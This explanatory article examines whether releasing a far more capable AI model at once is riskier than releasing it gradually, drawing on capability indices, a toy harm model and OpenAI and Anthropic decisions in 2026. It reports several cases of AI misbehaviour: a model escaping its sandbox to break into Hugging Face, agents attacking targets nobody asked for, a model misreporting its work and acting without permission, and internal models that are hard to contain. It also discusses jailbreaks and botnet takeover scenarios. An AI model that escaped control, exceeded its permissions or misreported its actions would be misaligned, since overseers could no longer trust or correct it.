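# Sudden or gradual: whether releasing a much more capable AI model all at once is riskier, and how often capabilities jump

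## Capability jumps, release jumps and takeoff

A small number of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models. Each company decides when to release a new model to the public, and so how much better it is than the last one. People disagree about whether a far stronger model is more dangerous when it arrives in one step than when the same ability arrives in several. Some think many small releases are safer for the public because users and developers can find faults and adjust along the way. Others think the size of each step matters much less than what the model can do, or what the company does with it before release. The dispute also involves a factual question about how often AI ability increases in large steps.

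If OpenAI released nothing more until GPT-7, and GPT-7 was far better than anything the public had used, most people would call that a jump, but it could still be exactly the model that anyone extending the trend line would have expected. As of December 2026, there is no public GPT-7. OpenAI's current series, GPT-6, began in early September with GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Work on the successors is well under way. Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, says 80 to 90% of the company's research is aimed at GPT-7, GPT-8 and later models, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *GPT-6还没玩明白，OpenAI高管：八九成研究已押向GPT-7、GPT-8* (2026).

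### From training to release

A frontier model passes through four stages, which overlap in practice. First, the company trains it on huge amounts of text and then on tasks where good results strengthen the behaviour that led to them. Second, the company tests it for usefulness and dangerous abilities. Third, in what is called "internal deployment", staff use it inside the company, including for research on the next model. Fourth, the company releases it, usually as an online service that it can monitor, change or withdraw. Some developers instead publish the model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* advises developers who share weights to consider how a malicious party might modify them.

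A company can wait at any of these stages. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models in August 2026 over security and alignment concerns. Testing also takes time, typically at least one to two weeks for the standard evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A company could also bar its own researchers from using a finished model for a fixed period, so that the model does not speed up work on its successor before anyone has studied it. Or it could use the model freely in-house and delay only the public release, which opens an internal gap, the difference in ability between the company's best internal model and its best public one.

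A company that delays only the public release of a stronger model may still be running it on its own servers, where it could misuse the model or lose control of it. Stopping training early avoids these risks because the company then has no stronger model. All these delays look the same from outside, since the public sees only months without a release.

A company can also release a model in steps, by size, feature or group of users (a staged release), or give it only to chosen users (a restricted release). A cheaper version can change who uses an ability without making the best available models more capable. For example, OpenAI followed Astra on 22 September with the faster and less expensive Sol and Luna, as 新智元 notes.

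### Three things that people call a jump

A *capability jump* occurs when a new model is much more capable than one would have forecast from the earlier trend in development. A *release jump* is the difference in ability between a newly released model and the best model previously available to the public from any company. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long that period lasts, though some writers define them by economic growth instead. In one common account of a fast takeoff, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement.

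Capability jumps, release jumps and takeoff can each happen without the others. A company that improves its models steadily but releases them once a year produces release jumps without a capability jump. If a company finds a much better training method but releases weakened versions month by month, the public sees a capability jump as gradual improvement. A takeoff could be over in a year and still reach users in small weekly improvements, or it could take decades and include one or two sudden, large jumps.

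### The arithmetic of waiting

Putting numbers on a release jump requires a scale that lasts longer than any one test. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which developers score models, tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out. Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The method works through overlap: where the same models have taken several benchmarks, their results show which benchmarks are harder. Each benchmark then has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and a model of capability *C* has an expected score of roughly

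1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

which is an S-shaped curve running from near zero to near one. The fitting procedure looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the scores at once.

The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A steady rise in ECI can look abrupt on a single benchmark because, where the benchmark's curve is steep, a small gain in capability changes the benchmark score a lot.

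According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). If that pace stays fixed and only the time between releases varies, each release jump is 14 points divided by the number of releases a year. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for progress at twice the speed.

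| Time between releases | Step at 14 points a year | Step at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Two months | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Six months | 7 | 14 |
| One year | 14 | 28 |

In every row the underlying progress is smooth. The yearly release is six times the size of the two-monthly one only because the company waited six times as long. If the pace of progress doubles, every step doubles too, and a developer that wants to keep its steps at 2.3 points has to release every month instead of every two.

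The two-monthly row is close to what has happened. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on the index, about one every 1.7 months, raising it by a little over two points on average. OpenAI made ten of the thirteen. A long pause in OpenAI's releases would therefore matter a good deal, but it would not produce a 14-point release jump by itself, because Google, Anthropic and others would keep releasing models. The public would get a year's progress in one day only if all the leading companies held back, or if one company were a year ahead of the rest.

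A capability jump is calculated differently. A large one is usually called a *discontinuity*, meaning progress far above the earlier trend. Its size in years is the new model's score minus the score the trend predicted for that date, divided by the trend's yearly rate. If the trend is 14 points a year, a model that beats the last record by 14 points after a year has a discontinuity of zero. A model that beats it by 16.3 points after only two months has a discontinuity of one year, because the trend accounts for 2.3 of those points and the other 14 are a year's worth of progress.

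The same calculation applies to GPT-7. Extended to the first week of December 2026, Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 169, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 165 to 175 for the next record model. If the public had received nothing new since June, when the record was about 162, and GPT-7 then scored 170, users would notice a step of eight points, more than three times the usual size, but the score would be within the prediction interval. A score of 185 would be a discontinuity, more than a year ahead of the trend.

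### Telling a jump from a change of speed

In real data, a one-time jump and faster progress can occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that when reasoning models appeared, the index made a one-time jump and began rising two to three times as fast. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress unless the analyst corrects for them, so Epoch checked its result by interpolating between releases.

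Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI, is a sharper case. It combines Epoch's method with Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and Anthropic has included it in its system cards, the test reports that accompany new models, since the card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's blog post, explains that Anthropic publishes it only as a plot, so outsiders have to estimate the values from the picture. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, says the index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with too little overlap for direct comparison with the public ECI. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 before, and that the values for older models shifted slightly. AECI does, however, cover models that the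 public cannot use.

That is why the difference between a single step and a faster rate matters to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research, though METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay, who redrew the graph,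 thinks a step at Mythos followed by a more moderate speed-up also fits the data quite well.

After a pure jump, progress returns to its old rate and the next release two months later again adds 2.3 points, whereas if the speed of progress has doubled, every later release at that interval adds twice as much. A handful of data points over one year may not be enough to tell which has happened.

### What the scores mean in work

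Because index points are hard to picture, much of the debate uses *time horizon* instead. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

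When ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. On that conversion, a 2.3-point release lengthens the tasks a model can do by about 40%, and a 14-point release after a year's wait makes them seven times as long. The conversion deserves some distrust. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time moved less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Comparisons of the pace of progress are therefore safer than claims about what one model can do. Measurements above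 16 hours were also unreliable on the task set METR was using in May 2026.

Both measures favour work that a computer can check. ECI can underrate a specialised model and overrate one whose developer tuned it to the benchmarks. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives updated measurements that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026) says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from ECI are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's.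 So a 14-point release jump could be a very large step in programming but a modest one in work that depends on judgment.

### The risks and the four positions

OpenAI sorts the possible failures into misuse by people, misaligned AI and disruption of society. Splitting the last into economic disruption and concentration of power helps when judging release size, because delay affects the two differently.

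Misuse, such as fraud or attacks on computer systems, mostly requires access to the model, so the risk rises on the day of release, when attackers and unprepared defenders get the same new ability together. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it, can begin during internal deployment, so withholding the model from the public does not prevent it. Economic disruption depends on how much time workers and firms have to adapt, as well as on the model's price and how fast people adopt it. Concentration of power, unlike misuse, becomes a greater risk when release is delayed, because the longer a company or government keeps a much stronger model to itself, the greater its advantage over everyone else.

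People who weigh these risks differently take four positions. Supporters of iterative deployment, including OpenAI, want companies to release models regularly and in small steps, so that developers and society can learn from each one before a stronger one arrives. Supporters of restriction want companies to hold back the strongest models, or give them only to chosen users such as defenders of computer systems, until protections are in place. A third group doesn't want companies to use models in-house that are stronger than those the public has. Others think the size of the jump at release matters less than what the model can do, how well its developer has secured it and how fast the whole field is moving.

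## The case for frequent releases in small steps

The best-known argument for iterative deployment is in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It argued that the world should move gradually rather than suddenly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. To make the transition gradual, the company planned to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the real world.

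OpenAI argued that it is hard to plan for a system nobody has used. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, it pointed out, so it would rather release a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 shows how much testing inside a company can miss. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman recalls that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use the product before launch. Staff already had GPT-4, which had finished training that August, and the older model in ChatGPT looked so poor by comparison that Brockman did not expect people to love it. After launch, demand broke one system after another, including the login. The people who knew the model best had misjudged how the public would respond to it. That was not a safety failure, but misuse also depends on the public's response.

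A gradual transition also gives everyone else time to adjust. OpenAI wanted people and policymakers to experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, so that the economy could adapt and governments could regulate it. A school, for instance, can change its exams when chatbots write passable essays, before they write excellent ones. Early mistakes should also do little harm, because early models are weak.

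Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI tied this policy to a forecast. It had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, developers could learn little from today's models about the one that mattered, and could prepare only by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, the current model is the best available guide to the next one, and OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

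This only works if each model resembles the next. OpenAI grants that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are useful but not definitive for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and each one changes little, and he is not convinced that OpenAI's systems differ so little from one to the next (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

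Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already suggested smaller steps in a Stanford talk published by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme. He said that a major update every couple of years was no longer enough and that more capable models should be released in finer steps, though OpenAI did not yet know how to do this. The company has since at least released models more often, with a record-setting model about every two months up to June 2026.

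Frequent releases can shrink release jumps without preventing capability jumps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about loss of control, raised this problem when Altman circulated a draft of the 2023 essay. Soares expected sharp changes regardless of OpenAI's release schedule. The draft said that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a situation in which society has one shot to get things right. The published essay uses "minimize", a more modest claim that is easier to defend.

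### The GPT-2 release

In its 2025 post, OpenAI gives the release of GPT-2 as one example of its old attitude. GPT-2 was a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, though a few news outlets got access to a demonstration of the full model. OpenAI said it was worried, as The Decoder notes, that people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

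OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months. The February version had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each was roughly two to three times the size of the last. Many academic researchers thought the warnings were overblown, some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the whole model.

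In 2025 OpenAI more or less sided with those critics. It described the GPT-2 decision as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent capabilities, and attributed it to the belief that AGI would come all at once. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about the release, replied on X that this was wrong about both the reasons for the decision and the way OpenAI released the model. According to Nolan, Brundage said that no part of the decision was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which Brundage considered iterative deployment already, and many security experts thanked the company for its caution.

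Brundage is clearly right about the method. The model came out in four sizes over nine months, each published after some experience with the one before, and OpenAI now recommends releasing models this way. Brundage was also there when the company made the decision, so his account of the motive carries some weight, although people can support the same decision for different reasons.

It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. GPT-2 did no great harm, but a precaution against a 5% risk will look unnecessary nineteen times out of twenty, so one harmless release is weak evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, adds that critics in 2019 were demanding the immediate open-weight release of the full model, when nobody knew what its effects would be. Since OpenAI could not take back a version once it was published, it could control only whether to publish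 the next size up, and a staged release preserved that choice.

Brundage worries that the 2025 account sets up a burden of proof under which OpenAI keeps releasing models unless people who raise concerns have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That would defeat one purpose of releasing in steps, which is to be able to act on weak evidence before it becomes strong.

### A model of gaps and defences

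A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the size of a step might matter. It is not evidence about real AI models.

Suppose that released ability and society's defences can both be measured on one scale, and that both start at zero. "Defences" here covers everything from software patches to new laws. The harm in each month is the square of the gap between them:

harm = (released ability − defences)²

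Defences rise by 1 a month, but only while there is some released ability ahead of them to learn from.

If a company releases 12 units of ability at once, the gap is 12 in the first month, 11 in the second and so on down to 1. Each month's harm is the square of the gap, so the total is 144 + 121 + … + 1 = 650. If the company instead releases 1 unit a month for twelve months, defences close each gap before the next release. The harm is then 1 a month, or 12 in total, so the single release does about 54 times as much harm.

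If defences gain only 0.5 a month, they need two years to catch up after the single jump, and total harm rises to 1,225. The small steps also do much worse, because each one arrives when defences have dealt with only half of the last. The gap reaches 6.5 by the twelfth month and takes another year to close, for a total of about 367. Small steps are still better, but by a factor of about 3 instead of 54, because most of their advantage came from defences keeping up.

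The table adds some variations. Harm is the square of the gap and defences improve only after a release, unless the table gives another rule.

| Assumptions | One jump of 12 | Monthly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Defences gain 1 a month | 650 | 12 |
| Defences gain 0.5 a month | 1,225 | 367 |
| Defences gain 1 a month; harm equals the gap, not its square | 78 | 12 |
| Defences gain 1 a month even with nothing released; the jump comes in month 12 | 1 | 12 |
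| Defences gain 0.5 a month even with nothing released; the jump comes in month 12 | 205 | 367 |
| Defences gain 1 a month; frequent releases double the pace of progress (first year only) | 650 | 818 |

### What could reverse the result

Squaring the gap widens the difference, but small steps do better even without squaring. If harm equals the gap, the single jump is still 6.5 times worse. The advantage disappears only if the size of the gap makes no difference, so that a month with a gap of 1 is as bad as a month with a gap of 12. That seems unlikely for most kinds of misuse. If a model finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, for example, more flaws stay open as its lead grows, until the defenders are overwhelmed.

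It matters much more whether defences need a public release to improve. In the fourth row they don't, and the result reverses. A company that keeps its model back for most of the year and then releases everything causes a twelfth of the harm, because society has spent the time preparing. The result also reverses in the fifth row, where defences are slow. So the case for small steps depends on there being things people can learn only from real use.

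The evidence is mixed on whether developers need to release models to learn from them. The ChatGPT launch suggests that companies are poor at predicting what the public will do. But Soares pointed out to Altman that developers can also learn from the systems they already have by studying how they work internally. Models can also come into contact with the real world without being released. In 2026, one of OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running AI safely, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI took a quarter of its production engineers off their usual work to secure the company, and that they used Astra to find weaknesses in its own systems, an example of private access to a model improving a company's defences.

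Brockman nevertheless thinks that restricting access hurts defenders. When models became good at cyberattacks, the first instinct was to limit access severely, and because the field kept moving, people who could have been strengthening their systems lost time. Brockman argues that attackers can simply use a ready-made tool, while defenders have to persuade their executives and keep a business running. If so, defences may gain closer to 0.5 a month than 1, and it matters a great deal who gets the model during the wait. Many more people could learn to defend themselves before the public release if the model were shared with many defenders rather than kept inside one company.

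Adding up the months also assumes that society can repair the damage and carry on. This is reasonable for scams and most disruption at work, but not for a pandemic that someone designed with an AI model's help, or for an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. Altman makes a similar distinction between some harm from AI, which he thinks the world must put up with, and catastrophic risks, which he thinks it should not accept, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

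Suppose an ability of 8 is enough for a catastrophe, whatever the state of defences. Monthly steps reach 8 in the eighth month, four months earlier than a single jump held until the twelfth. Small steps then help only if something goes wrong at 6 or 7 in a way that persuades the company to stop. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, subject to precautions, but says the policy can be great only if companies use it partly to work out when to stop. Mowshowitz would also allow companies to iterate more aggressively when they keep the weights to themselves, since they have better options if something goes badly. If the weights are open, nobody can take back a release, even when the step is small.

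The last row of the table shows what happens if frequent releases speed up the race between companies so that the whole field moves twice as fast. Ability then rises by 2 a month instead of 1, the gap widens every month, and small steps do more harm in a year than the single jump. The break-even point is a little under 1.9 a month, so frequent releases would have to speed up progress by almost 90% to cancel their benefit. That is a large increase to require when defences are quick, and holding back would also have to keep everyone else slow.

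It is hard to say how much a release speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered chiefly because it set off a huge increase in interest in and spending on language models. It also brought OpenAI more capital and helped turn it into a product company. Rivals can also learn from a model by training on its answers. A release can have all these effects without being a large step in ability. ChatGPT was a small step, running on a model that OpenAI's staff already considered outdated, yet it had a very large effect on investment.

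### Scott Alexander's objection

A company can release in small steps and still go too fast. The blogger Scott Alexander made this objection in 2023 in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. If OpenAI really wanted society to adjust to each model, he argued, it would release one, wait until society had fully adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release another. Instead, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was planning to announce GPT-4 soon afterwards. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of them. The company was gradual only in that it did not do years of research in secret and release the results all at once.

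The gap model strengthens the objection. With defences gaining 0.5 a month, splitting the jump of 12 into monthly steps reduces total harm from 1,225 to 367. If the same steps come every two months instead, defences close each gap before the next release and the total falls to 15. Slowing the releases cuts the remaining harm by 96%, whereas splitting the jump cut the original harm by 70%. When defences are slow, the time between releases matters at least as much as their size, so an argument for small steps doesn't by itself justify frequent ones.

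Alexander had not asked OpenAI why it was moving so fast, but reconstructed three possible reasons from similar debates. The most important is about timing. If the more responsible developers are two years ahead of the less responsible ones, they can use that lead only once, by slowing down until the others catch up. Slowing down now would give researchers two extra years to study chatbots that say rude things, while waiting until dangerous systems are close would give them two extra years with models that can teach them something about the real problem. On this view, a company should keep up its speed now to preserve the lead that would let it slow down later.

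A related argument is that fast progress now could slow later progress by using up the easy improvements early, leaving computing power as the limit. The last argument is that a frightening but limited accident might persuade governments to act, and that this would be better five years before truly dangerous systems arrive than five months before.

Alexander was sceptical of all three. Leads had not lasted, since Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. Alignment researchers told Alexander that existing models already gave them enough work. Above all, the plan required companies to become cautious just when their products were most valuable, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. The time left for research also seemed to be shrinking. Within a year, forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from about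 2043 to 2031, although Alexander thought this was an overreaction.

Later events support the point about leads. Other companies set three of the thirteen recent records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so OpenAI's lead was probably much less than two years. A company with a lead of a few months can't gain much research time by giving it up. Alexander's suspicion that OpenAI would not slow down looks weaker now, since the company slowed development and releases in August 2026. The 2023 essay also said it would probably be important for developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures. Coordination answers the race argument, because if all the leading companies wait, none of them loses its place.

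### OpenAI's position in late 2026

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment. In January 2026, Ziad Reslan of its product policy staff explained the rationale on Frazier and Reslan's podcast *Scaling Laws*. *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Altman told the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November that OpenAI deploys iteratively and that facing reality is the only way it knows to make the technology safe. He described the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere as lessons learned along the way.

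But the company now attaches firmer conditions. In September, Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress, and that OpenAI will slow or stop developing or deploying systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, set two thresholds for this, High and Critical. When OpenAI revised the framework, it explained that a model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a model at the Critical threshold could open up new ones. Brockman says that safety and alignment have almost become the bottleneck to development.

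Altman supported "pacing" AI development the same month and said that the shift towards safety would be worth the trade-offs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He added that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, as reported in Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The thresholds would not restrain a developer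 much if it could decide for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI has also moved toward staged releases. In June, at the Trump administration's request, it planned to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, in September, was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model in phases, starting with businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities.

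These are not reversals, since the 2023 essay warned that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, in which case OpenAI would significantly change its plans, and the 2025 post mentioned limiting some models to trusted users. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI also says that AI at around today's level should spread everywhere with little extra regulation, but it treats superintelligence as a separate case.

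OpenAI has therefore moved some way towards the procedure Alexander described, in which something has to happen between one model and the next. OpenAI proposes to wait for adequate safeguards, which a developer can build and test largely by itself. Alexander wanted companies to wait until society had adapted, which takes longer and is much harder to measure.

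## The case for holding the strongest models back

Iterative deployment works when people can survive the first mistakes and correct them. Supporters of restriction can accept it for ordinary models but reject it above some level of ability, because people would be learning from harms that are too large to accept, such as a pandemic.

Some abilities also do harm too quickly for anyone to learn much from early cases. Fraud builds up over many cases, so a developer can notice the first ones and respond, but a model that can break into well-protected systems could do serious damage in its first week, before most defenders had tried it. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and argued that regulation should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government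 should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Companies try to make such models safe to release by adding classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. Users keep finding ways around them, called jailbreaks. In its 2025 report on the safeguards it requires for models with weapons-relevant abilities, Anthropic assesses how well it can respond to new jailbreaks and gives early results from a trial of a recently discovered one.

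An occasional failure matters more for some abilities than for others. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000, and each attempt is independent. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one has got through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That would be an excellent filter for scam emails. For instructions that could start a pandemic, a company might want the chance of even one success in 1,000 attempts to be below 1%, so the classifier could miss only about one request in 100,000. Real attempts are not independent, since anyone who finds a working jailbreak can repeat it and share it. However, someone who gets an answer out of a model would still have much more to do to build a weapon.

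A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair a classifier overnight. If it releases the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot restore them. Releasing a model in order to learn from its use therefore stops making sense at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for online services.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei wants companies to slow the improvement of models as well as their release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that when people called for a pause in 2023, nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world, carry out cyberattacks or do much deceiving, and Amodei compared studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

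This resembles an argument Scott Alexander reconstructed in 2023, that a company should save its slowdown until there is something to learn from its models. Amodei thinks that point has come, and gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he reached those figures, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that the same misbehaviour does more damage in a more capable model.

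The extra time is mostly for alignment research. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and believes that one or two more years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Outside evaluators would use the time to confirm that companies had made their models safe, and the public would have longer to decide how it wants the technology used. To gain this time, he proposes that companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, which it could do alone.

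Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. But he wants laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. Laws could pace the frontier by capping the computing power companies use for AI research, or by blocking the training or deployment of new models until their safeguards catch up. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

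### What Anthropic paused

In the same essay Amodei disclosed several delays, which are easy to confuse.

| What Anthropic delayed | Who goes without | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The public | Until its misuse classifiers improve; no date |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic's own staff | During further testing and work on monitoring; no date |
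| Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | Nobody yet, since the model does not exist | January 2027 at the earliest, instead of November 2026 |

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, though Johnson's article opens as if it applied to the release. The pause in releases will end when a condition is met, not on a set date. Amodei says only that the pause began "recently", and doesn't name the models whose launches Anthropic pushed back. Customers keep the models they already had. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and remain available.

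Anthropic also had different reasons for the two decisions. It stopped releases because its classifiers did not meet the standard it wants for more capable models, which is the misuse argument. It delayed pretraining chiefly to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal. Amodei says no incident prompted the pretraining delay. Two incidents reported in late July did prompt an earlier pause, in which Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

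Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it moved earlier. The company's view of what safety requires seems to have changed quickly. In August, it said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

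### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or had not done. She said it was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission and to turn to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

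Each fault makes the other worse, because a user who gets a false report cannot tell that the model has overstepped. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had published did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

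OpenAI found both faults in internal tests, which counts against the idea that developers must release a model to learn what is wrong with it. The case also gives some support to small steps, because Jain could describe GPT-6.1 Astra as a regression by comparing it with a similar, slightly older model. However, the older model did not need to be public for OpenAI to make that comparison.

### The Axios report

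*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources "familiar with the internal debates", some inside the companies and some outside. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

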